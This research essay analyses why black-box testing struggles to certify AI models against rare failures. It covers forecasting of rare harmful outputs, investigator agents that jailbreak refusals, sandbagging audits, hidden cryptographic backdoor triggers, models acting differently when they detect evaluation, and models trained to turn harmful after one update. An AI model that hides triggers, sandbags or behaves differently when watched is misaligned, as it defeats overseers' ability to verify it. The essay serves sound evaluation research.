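These results concern parities, which are hard to learn but easy for a tester to notice. They provide little reassurance about conjunctions. If a model fails only when 20 parts all have their required values, flipping one part changes the outcome only on inputs that fail or are one part away from failing. The average sensitivity is 2 × 20/2^20, or about 0.00004, compared with 20 for the parity and zero for a model that never fails. By this measure, the model that rarely fails is almost as simple as the one that never fails, although these are the two systems a tester most needs to distinguish.

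Other measures of simplicity can have the same weakness. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) criticises average sensitivity and proposes noise stability instead. In its standard form, noise stability measures how little the output changes when the input is changed at random. Such changes alter the output of a 20-part conjunction in only about two cases in a million, so it looks nearly constant by this measure too.

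A conjunction is also easy for a network to represent. A single neuron can add up the 20 relevant parts and fire only if all of them are right. Training on random inputs would rarely produce this neuron, because all 20 parts would be right in only about one in a million examples. If many training examples had all 20 right, each part would be correlated with the behaviour, and the network could learn the parts one by one.

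### Typical models and one particular model

Evidence about what training tends to produce tells us about most models, but it is not enough to certify a particular one. This gap is clearest for functions that a transformer can compute but training seldom finds, such as parity. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity for inputs of every length, and construct a four-layer transformer that does. Their construction avoids several unrealistic features of earlier ones, such as position codes that depend on the length of the whole input. Someone could therefore set a transformer's weights by hand to compute parity, even though training seldom finds such weights.

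The tendency can still inform a tester's initial estimate. Suppose one in 100 models trained in a certain way has a failure with a 20-part trigger, and the rest never fail. A tester sends 10,000 random queries to one of these models and sees no failures. A model with the trigger would pass all of them 99% of the time, so the probability that this model has the trigger falls only from 1% to 0.99%. Nearly all the tester's confidence comes from the assumed figure of one in 100, which the studies of parity and sensitivity do not measure for any language model in use.

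## Searching for and forecasting rare behaviour in language models

If one prompt leads to a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and another once in ten billion, a tester who samples one reply to each will almost certainly record two passes. Researchers have used such differences in probability to forecast the worst result among far more prompts than they test, and to guide a search for prompts that fail. Both uses depend on whether a prompt close to a trigger is more likely to produce a harmful reply than one far from it.

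### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each test prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to that prompt shows the behaviour. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest elicitation probability estimates p(1,000), and the tenth highest estimates p(100). They aim to forecast p(n) when n is far larger than the number of test prompts.

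They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls along a straight line at high scores. With ψ(n) as the score of p(n), this gives

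ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares and extend the line to larger n. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives a power law, −ln p(n) = C·n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent halves when the prompts are ten times rarer, and extending that pattern gives a forecast of 10^−2 for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1 for one in 100,000. A tester who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, and the 3/m rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate. By the forecast, however, the worst of 100,000 prompts will probably fail about one time in ten.

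Nothing guarantees that a particular model and behaviour follow the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues motivate the pattern by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, then compare the forecasts with data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because they could get this probability directly from a single run of the model.

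They also generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that give a model its role) for ordinary uses such as sales or medicine. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

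| What they forecast | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Error, top-ten line | Error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful sentence | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts on which a harmful key word is likely | 100–1,000 | not applicable | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

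An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of more than 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of more than 3,000. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the normal curve 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 test prompts to 90,000 were better, with 86% within a factor of ten.

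The errors in the last row are small partly because the task has only two possible answers, so the highest probability is rarely tiny and there is less room to be wrong. The error rose to 0.19 where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

A model can give harmful information in many ways that a fixed sentence doesn't capture, so Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. The average error was 0.17 over up to 10,000 deployment prompts. But sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 test prompts takes 100,000 queries, so without access to output probabilities, the method saves the most queries when the deployment is much larger than that.

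Sampling from a modified model can reduce the number of replies needed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shift a model's internal activity so that harmful replies become more common, then weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. The same reweighting lets one test set be used for several deployment distributions. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. However, it requires white-box access.

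Angell and colleagues show that testing a single reply to each request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Rewording a request without hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten, so a result for one wording is weak evidence about another.

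### A trigger that no test prompt comes near

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, the forecast can miss a rare trigger. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−9, and each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the size of the exponent by 10%. The forecast for the worst of ten million prompts is then about one in 200,000.

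Suppose the model also has a trigger of 20 on/off factors that makes it fail every time and, as in the earlier examples, occurs in about one prompt in a million. A set of 1,000 test prompts has a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. If the set doesn't include it, the ten highest scores and the forecast are the same as before. But about ten of the ten million deployment prompts contain the trigger, and for these the elicitation probability is 1.

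The result changes if near misses raise the score. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10^−10 when none of the 20 values is right and grows by the same factor with each right value, reaching 1 when all are right. The best ten of 1,000 test prompts will typically have 15 to 17 right values and elicitation probabilities between 0.3% and 3%. Extending a line through their scores gives a forecast of roughly one half for the highest probability among a million prompts, which is too low but still high enough that an evaluator would not ignore it.

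The measured errors were unlikely to reveal this weakness. A set of 90,000 deployment prompts has only about an 8% chance of containing a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts, so the forecasts would usually look accurate even if such a trigger existed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their largest extrapolations cover about three powers of ten, a range they chose because checking forecasts for millions or billions of prompts would take too much compute.

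### Training a model to search

An adaptive tester can use elicitation probabilities to choose the next prompt. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another, the target, behave in a specified way. The investigator first learns to predict prompts from replies, using ordinary prompts and the target's replies to them. It then proposes several prompts for a desired reply, and further training favours those that make the reply more likely.

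The target's log-probability for the desired reply gives the search partial feedback, like the earlier count of right values. Raising the reply's probability from 10^−60 to 10^−30 is a large improvement, but someone who only sampled replies would see no difference.

Training takes many queries, but the investigator can then reuse what it learned. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a million pairs of prompts and replies for the first stage. Each of the four later rounds used 25,000 desired replies with five candidate prompts each, which brought the total run on the target to about 1.5 million prompts. After training, they tried 25 prompts for each new desired reply and kept the best one.

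With 25 prompts per behaviour, the investigator made Llama 3.1 8B support 85% of 3,600 false claims and show 81% of 3,804 behaviours based on descriptions of psychiatric disorders. But these behaviours were not very rare. An investigator that had completed only the first stage, without feedback on its own prompts, reached 82% and 76%. Feedback helped much more with 50 harmful requests that the target had learned to refuse, raising the success rate from 42% to 98%.

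Li and colleagues also tried training the investigator directly on a grader's verdict about the target's reply. This worked significantly worse than first finding a reply the grader would accept and then searching for a prompt that made it likely. Measuring progress towards a particular reply seems to give the search more information.

Even this kind of training can lack a useful signal for the rarest behaviours, because nearly every prompt gets the same low score. To address this, Transluce, a non-profit lab that took part in the investigator work, developed a smoother score called the propensity bound, which Schwettmann (2025) describes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. The method samples replies from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily, and takes into account how likely the target was to give the same replies.

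In the simplest case, every reply from the proposal model shows the behaviour. Let p be the probability that the target gives a particular reply, and q the probability that the proposal model gives it. The average of ln(p/q) over the proposal model's replies is at most the logarithm of the target's failure probability, so its exponential is a lower bound on that probability. Suppose the proposal model gives two harmful replies equally often, and the target gives them with probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000. The bound is one in 50,000, while the true probability is slightly above one in 10,000. A prompt that makes either reply more likely raises the bound, even when failures are still too rare to appear in sampling.

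Transluce used the bound to guide investigators against several open models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that introduces the lab, the search found previously unknown behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Random prompts would rarely reveal these behaviours. Schwettmann points out that such a search does not show how likely the situations are in real use, and that estimating this requires user data or realistic simulations.

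Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* that search stalls when nearly every prompt scores zero and works better when some prompts get intermediate scores.

An investigator has no such scores to follow when a failure requires several factors together and inputs with almost all of them leave the target's probabilities unchanged. The investigator may still guess well if the trigger resembles something in its training data, just as testing in an order learned from other vision-language models found more failures than random testing. But 25 guesses are unlikely to find an arbitrary combination of 20 factors. If a search finds nothing, the behaviour may be absent, or it may exist without any partial signal to guide the search towards it.

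### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often a rare output occurs without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, tested this idea on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each distribution, they asked how often the model would rate a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

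One study ran 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution through the model to find the true frequencies of output tokens, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would probably not produce a given token even once.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that produce the token and reweighted the results. Both needed white-box access because they used gradients, which show how a small change to each input token would affect the output. One method adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other changed one token at a time but scored the whole input, so it could also find combinations. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are more likely to respond to interactions between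 tokens. Adjusting each token separately can miss outputs that depend on whether the last two tokens match.

A third method estimated the probability without finding any example of the behaviour. It split the model's final internal activity on each input into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This method did better than random sampling but worse than the two searches.

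Wu and Hilton still consider this approach promising, because estimating the probability of a behaviour can be easy even when finding an input that causes it is infeasible. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives that output a probability of one in 2^256.

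Access to a model's internals could help an evaluator detect the hidden 20-part conjunction. If a single neuron detects the trigger, as in the previous section, its sum is higher for an input with 19 correct parts than for one with 10, even though the model's output is the same. An evaluator who recorded this sum on a few thousand random inputs and fitted a normal curve would estimate that all 20 parts are correct about once in 94,000 inputs. The true rate is once in 1,048,576, so the estimate is about eleven times too high, but the evaluator would know that the failure is possible. It is much harder to find the right neuron among billions, in a network that may spread the calculation over many of them.

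Parulekar and Liu (2026) later improved on both kinds of method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. On the same benchmark, they found that the searches often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. The method that recombined internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They propose dividing the rare event into levels. Their method keeps the samples of internal activity that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. A probability of about one in a million could then be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of 20 steps, each one half.

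Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate, but the older one did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Their method moves through a fitted distribution of the model's internal activity, which does not always match what real inputs produce, and they attribute some severe underestimates to this mismatch. Moving up the levels also requires a measure that rises as the model gets closer to producing the rare output. They use the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token.

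*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and uses the weights to calculate how that distribution changes at each layer. In some cases it was more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. So far it works for simple networks with random weights, not for trained language models.

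Other methods from 2026 estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a rare reply. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly edits a reply and accepts or rejects each edit. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal activity to identify partial replies that seem likely to lead to the event, and sample more heavily from them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that sampling from a modified model can give very unreliable estimates if that model rarely produces some of the failures that the original is prone to. None of these methods can reveal a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain.

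### What planted behaviours show about unknown ones

Forecasts and trained investigators both need someone to describe the behaviour first, so that a grader can recognise it. To test whether auditors can find problems without a description, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask a separate team or an automated agent to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that such agents uncovered a hidden goal and other planted problems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. They found that black-box detection of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) was unreliable, while further training on correct demonstrations restored the models' performance.

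If auditors miss a planted behaviour, a model can have such a behaviour and still pass the test, so a pass cannot certify that the behaviour is absent. Success is harder to interpret. If auditors find all of ten planted behaviours, the exact form of the 3/m rule gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share they would miss. To lower the bound to 1%, they would have to find 299 planted behaviours without a miss. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models in total, say they cannot give statistical guarantees.

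Even this bound covers only behaviours planted in the same way. A behaviour that arises by accident in training may have a different kind of trigger from those researchers choose to plant. The behaviour could be easier to find, for example if the model writes about it in its reasoning, or harder, if it depends on a combination that nobody thought to plant. Finding triggers that combine two or three factors provides no evidence about finding triggers that combine 20.

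Auditors can also look for problems without deciding in advance exactly which ones. Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog how its researchers imagine situations where an AI agent could do harm, simulate them with an automated auditing tool called Petri, and read the transcripts. They report the concerning behaviours they find, with rough estimates of how often each occurs. This can reveal behaviours that no benchmark tests for, but only in situations that the researchers imagine or the tool generates.

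## Designing an evaluation in the light of the bounds

Suppose an evaluator lists 1,000 on/off factors and sends a model one million queries, and the model passes every one. The conclusions the evaluator can draw depend on how they chose the queries and what they are willing to assume about the model.

### What a million passes support

Suppose first that a coin toss set each factor in each query. There are about 1.2 × 10^33 ways to pick 13 factors and give each a value. The queries almost certainly contain all of these combinations, since the formula used earlier for covering arrays gives an average of about 10^−20 missing. For 14 factors, an average of about 530 million combinations would be missing, and covering them all would take about 1.3 million random queries.

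If a model always gives the same answer to the same input and passes all the queries, no combination of 13 or fewer values is a trigger. To conclude that no input fails, the evaluator must also assume that every failure has a trigger of at most 13 factors.

The change between 13 and 14 factors is less abrupt than it looks, because the queries would still detect almost any particular 14-factor trigger. The table gives the chance of detecting longer triggers.

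| Factors in the trigger | Chance that a million random queries include it |
|---|---|
| 14 | over 99.99% |
| 18 | 97.8% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 25 | 2.9% |
| 30 | 0.09% |

If the model was fixed before the evaluator drew the queries, the passes therefore rule out triggers of up to 18 factors with 95% confidence. A developer who had seen the queries beforehand could avoid them, leaving only the claim about 13 factors. The limit of 18 also falls to about 14 if the model's replies are random and a trigger causes a failure in only one run out of twenty.

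Now suppose the evaluator drew the million queries at random from a log of real use. The 3/m rule bounds the failure rate in such use at three in a million, with 95% confidence. A service with ten million requests a day could still fail up to 30 times a day.

Queries from real use cover far fewer combinations than uniform queries do. If each factor is on in one request out of ten, independently of the others, six given factors are all on in one request in a million, and the log sample misses more than a third of such sets of six. Uniform queries, however, put no limit on the failure rate in real use, because they have about 500 factors on at once and customers' requests may never have that many.

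Neither set of queries supports the claim that the model never fails. There are about 10^301 possible inputs, and both results are compatible with a failure on any untested input. The table shows how an evaluator could word the claims instead.

| Queries | Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform settings | "No combination of up to 13 of the listed factor values always makes this version fail." | The grader recognises failures, and replies are repeatable |
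| Uniform settings | "No input made up of the listed factors makes this version fail." | The same, and no failure needs more than 13 factors |
| Real use | "With 95% confidence, this version fails on fewer than three in a million requests like those in the June log." | The grader recognises failures, and the draws were random and independent |

The third claim is about requests like those in the log. Applying it to next year's customers assumes that they will send similar requests. The 95% accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, so an evaluator who doubts that assumption should be less than 95% confident that the claim will hold next year.

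### Dividing the queries between methods

Few evaluators would spend the whole million on one method. Here is one possible division.

| Queries | Method | Result if all of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | Random draws from real use | Failure rate in that use below five in a million, with 95% confidence |
| 100,000 | Uniform random settings, to cover combinations | No trigger of up to ten listed factors |
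| 200,000 | Combinations that made similar models fail, most frequent first | No numerical bound |
| 100,000 | Reserve for adaptive tests | No numerical bound |

Reducing the uniform queries from a million to 100,000 lowers coverage by only three factors, because each additional factor roughly doubles the number of queries needed. The bound on the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so cutting the draws to 600,000 raises the bound from three in a million to five in a million. Accepting these two small losses leaves 300,000 queries for finding failures.

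The tests based on similar models' failures, which did best in the experiments on vision-language models, should come first. If these tests reveal a failure and the developer repairs the model, any random draws made before the repair will have tested only the old version.

The reserve is for the halving search, which takes about 200 queries to find 20 relevant factors, so the reserve is enough to explain about 500 failures. The search has to start from a failure. If there are none, the evaluator could follow up passing outputs that looked odd or, if the provider reveals probabilities, prompts that made a harmful reply unusually likely.

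Only the random draws from real use count towards the 3/m rule. An evaluator who saw no failures in a million queries would be wrong to report a failure rate below three in a million here, because 400,000 of the queries came from other distributions.

The split between random draws and searching depends on the product. A form-filling tool with the same customers every month has a log that should resemble its future requests, so most of its test budget could go on random draws from that log. More of a public chatbot's budget should go on searching, because past requests are a poor guide to what an attacker will try. A new product has no log, so the evaluator would have to run a pilot first.

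### Are the worst cases too unnatural to matter?

One objection is that real models do not resemble the functions in the proofs, which fail on a single input, on an interval with random end points, or on inputs chosen by a hash function. Training tends to produce simpler functions, and NIST's records contain no software failure involving more than six factors. On this view, the bounds describe models that nobody will encounter, and a million passed tests are much stronger evidence than the proofs suggest.

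The objection may well be correct about most models, but it assumes that long triggers do not occur. Under the bounds, a second million uniform queries would extend full coverage from 13 factors to 14, and extending the claim from there to all 1,000 factors depends entirely on that assumption. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude from their circuit theorem that guarantees over every task in a family require explicit structure linking the model to the tasks.

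The passes are not evidence for this assumption, because a model with a 40-factor trigger would almost certainly pass every uniform query too. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of how models fail or what training produces, and it is currently thin. The software records cover only conventional programs and failures that someone noticed. The experiments on neural networks combined at most four changes. Training is known to favour simplicity by some measures, but a conjunction of 20 factors counts as simple by those measures.

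The objection is right in several common situations. A claim about the failure rate under a stated distribution needs no assumption about triggers, so worst-case functions are irrelevant to it. They are also irrelevant to a developer who only wants to find and repair failures, or to compare two versions. The objection is also right when there is good independent evidence of structure. For example, if a permission check is a short piece of ordinary code that reads four on/off settings, 16 tests cover every combination.

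Evaluators cannot assume that the worst case is unlikely when somebody may have built it on purpose. Srivastava gives a construction in which every input has two halves. The model applies a secret function to the second half and misbehaves only if the result equals the first half. Someone with the key to this function can compute a matching second half for any first half, so they can make every input in deployment a trigger. If each half has 128 bits, a tester without the key who makes a million random queries has about a 3 in 10^33 chance of including a trigger. Training's general tendency towards simple functions does not protect against this, because the person planting the trigger is not relying on ordinary training. White-box access could help, because an evaluator who managed to read the secret function from the weights could pick any second half, compute the matching first half, and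 trigger the failure at once.

A less contrived problem is that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. A combination of many details may reveal the test, and if those details are present in every query, the evaluator never varies them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the parts of its reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Covert actions were frequent enough for testing to find, but the measured rate was only about half the rate without reasoning about evaluation, and more queries of the same kind would not have corrected it.

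### Accepting fewer inputs

An evaluator who cannot test enough of the inputs can ask the developer to accept fewer of them. If software fixes 981 of the 1,000 factors before an input reaches the model, 524,288 inputs remain, and the million queries are enough to test them all. If the model passes every test, the results support the claim that no accepted input fails, without any assumption about interactions. The claim still depends on repeatable replies, correct grading and a working filter, but the filter can be ordinary software that people can read and verify.

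For most language models, this would remove the reason for using one, but a narrower rule may be acceptable. In the email example, the developer could require confirmation before sending whenever the inbox contains messages from outside the company. This makes one pair of factor values impossible, and so removes every trigger that contains the pair, whether the trigger has two factors or 200.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes staged access among its examples of safety measures, along with filtering inputs and outputs. In staged access, a provider starts with vetted users and expands access as evidence from real use comes in.

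### Monitoring real use

Deployment soon produces more inputs than any test. If a model fails on one request in a million and receives ten million requests a day, it fails about ten times a day. A monitor that detects half of these failures would catch at least one on more than 99% of days. If the developer first released the model to 1% of its traffic, the first failure would occur after about ten days on average, and the monitor might take twice as long to detect one.

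This works for harm that people can tolerate or undo. If a failure must not happen even once, the monitor has to block the action before it takes effect, and the monitor's failure to catch a bad action then matters as much as the model's failure in taking it.

Unlike the other methods, logs also let evaluators check whether customers' requests still resemble the test distribution, and they contain failing inputs from which a halving search can start. Under the Code of Practice, providers should analyse the root cause of serious incidents and report the inputs involved.

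### Probing the model's internal activity

With white-box access, an evaluator could look for the condition inside the model that leads to failure, even if it rarely appears in the outputs. Srivastava analyses a probe, a test of the model's internal activity that labels each input as a trigger or not. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags, and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for guessing. According to Srivastava's theorem, the evaluator can estimate the average deployment loss to within ε_R, with probability of error at most η, from

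(18/(γ²ε_R²)) · ln(12/η)

random deployment inputs and as many from the test distribution. The table shows the number of each for η = 5%.

| Probe | γ | Error of 5 percentage points | Error of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 39,500 | 987,000 |
| Flags 90% of triggers and 5% of other inputs | 0.85 | 54,600 | 1.37 million |
| Flags 75% of triggers and 25% of other inputs | 0.5 | 158,000 | 3.95 million |

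Srivastava presents probing as a way around the black-box bounds because the formula does not contain the rate at which triggers occur in testing. Probing is of no use for very small failure rates, however, because an error of three in a million would take about 11 trillion inputs of each kind, even with a perfect probe.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator has a random sample of deployment inputs, which the black-box evaluators in Srivastava's other theorems did not have. An evaluator with such a sample could run the model on it and grade the outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 graded outputs are enough for an error of one percentage point, whereas the perfect probe requires nearly a million. The evaluator therefore gets around the black-box bound because of the deployment sample, not the probe.

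Srivastava shows that testing on a stand-in for the deployment distribution can add an error of up to the loss gap L multiplied by the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the example of Portuguese messages with scanned forms, that distance was about two percentage points, twice the failure rate the evaluator was trying to detect.

A probe is most useful for estimating how common triggers are. Suppose the second probe in the table flags 13.5% of deployment inputs. It would flag 5% if there were no triggers, so the evaluator subtracts 5% and divides by γ to get an estimated trigger rate of 10%. An estimate with an error of one percentage point takes about 25,500 deployment inputs, and nobody has to grade the outputs.

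The calculation depends on knowing the probe's accuracy. If the probe flags 6% of harmless inputs instead of the assumed 5%, a model without any triggers appears to have them on 1.2% of inputs. The share of triggers that the probe flags is even harder to measure, because that requires known triggers. An evaluator looking for an unknown trigger has none, and could only measure the probe on planted ones.

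The proof also has a mistake that affects imperfect probes. Some flagged inputs are false alarms, so Srivastava corrects the average loss on flagged inputs. The correction leaves out how many inputs the probe flags. Suppose 1% of inputs are triggers and the model fails on exactly those. With the second probe and unlimited data, the formulas give an average loss of −1.5% instead of 1%. Restoring the missing weights fixes the error, but if the losses come from deployment inputs, the probe cancels out and the formula reduces to the average loss on those inputs.

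Probes can still reveal things that the outputs do not. Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, cited by Apollo Research, combined probes with a tool that translates internal activity into text. The analysis found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, while its output expressed this suspicion in only 0.8%.

White-box access also allows methods other than probes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list gradient-based attacks, studies of the network's internal mechanisms, and further training to bring out dormant abilities. They also describe outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. For the million-query evaluator, this may be more useful than the weights, because it helps supply the list of factors and the deployment distribution,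 which the queries cannot provide.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum, partly because the results show how the system behaves, whatever is inside it. That is a good reason to keep black-box tests alongside white-box ones, since a finding about internal activity is evidence about harm only once it is linked to behaviour.

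### Why a certificate does not survive an update

Testing a model on every possible input would still not show how it will behave after more training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs on all inputs and still behave differently after a single training step on harmless data.

Two models that give the same output for every input can still respond differently to the same training step. For example, a network can multiply its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. One model has w₁ = w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no query can distinguish them. Each is then trained for one step on the same example, where the input is 1 and the target is 2, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other.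 In the first model, both weights rise to 1.1, and the output for an input of 1 rises to 1.21. In the second, w₁ rises to 10.01 and w₂ to 1.1, and the output rises to 11.01.

The proof does the same with matrices. It multiplies one layer by an invertible matrix A and the next by the inverse of A, which leaves every output unchanged but alters the effect of training. Under mild conditions, A can be chosen so that one training step on a given set of data makes the model produce any particular forbidden output. Bakman and colleagues state in a two-page summary of the work that a layer of width h can hide up to h − 1 forbidden responses in this way.

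They also trained two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, to behave well until an update. The training rewarded safe answers from the current weights and harmful answers from the weights after one further training step on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the share of safe replies to the harmful prompts in AdvBench before and after a single training step on various harmless data.

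| Model | Before | Same Alpaca data | Other Alpaca data | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Other versions of the fragile Llama model began to give wrong answers to trivia questions (accuracy fell from 54.9% to 6.2%) or revealed all the supposedly private information they had withheld. The maths data had little effect, so the hidden behaviour depended on an update fairly similar to the one used in training. It also depended on the step size, since the method failed with steps ten times smaller.

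Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They also acknowledge that their language models, unlike the ones in the proof, are not exact copies of safe models, so a thorough enough set of queries might expose them. They argue that a developer could add the queries of any fixed benchmark to the training data. This tactic would not work against random queries drawn after training.

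The million passes therefore apply only to the set of weights that was tested. A developer who updates a model every month and wants the same bound for each version needs a million new queries a month, or other evidence about what the update changed. If customers can train their own versions, each version is a new function. An evaluator with permission to train the model could instead apply typical updates to copies of it and test the copies. These tests would detect the fragile models in the table if the trial updates resembled the real ones.

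### What the rules say about access and claims

EU law treats access for the regulator separately from access for evaluators who work with a developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reports that a regulation on how providers must grant this access entered into force on 10 August 2026. An earlier draft also listed model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

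For other evaluators, the main text is the Code of Practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can show compliance with the law in other ways.

Under the Code of Practice, evaluation teams get "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes internal activations, gradients, raw output scores, the model's written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safety measures. They also get relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. External evaluators are entitled to adequate access on the same terms, subject to security checks. After release, providers give some independent evaluators free access to the model, though an ordinary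 API can be enough.

Much depends on how "adequate" and "appropriate" are interpreted. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice, and that external evaluators often get limited access and little information or time. Apollo Research, which tests models for the leading labs and would benefit from more access, wants a fixed minimum level of access that includes internal activations and permission to train the model. It also proposes that external evaluators get whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show it is unnecessary.

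The Code of Practice comes close to what the bounds require for wording the results. Providers must justify why they consider the risks acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use, and its examples of good practice include using large enough samples and varying individual parts of an evaluation. It sets no confidence level or number of queries, and does not require providers to report how many factors the tests varied together.

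Providers must also describe the access that their internal and external evaluators had. Casper and colleagues called for this in 2024, arguing that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods.

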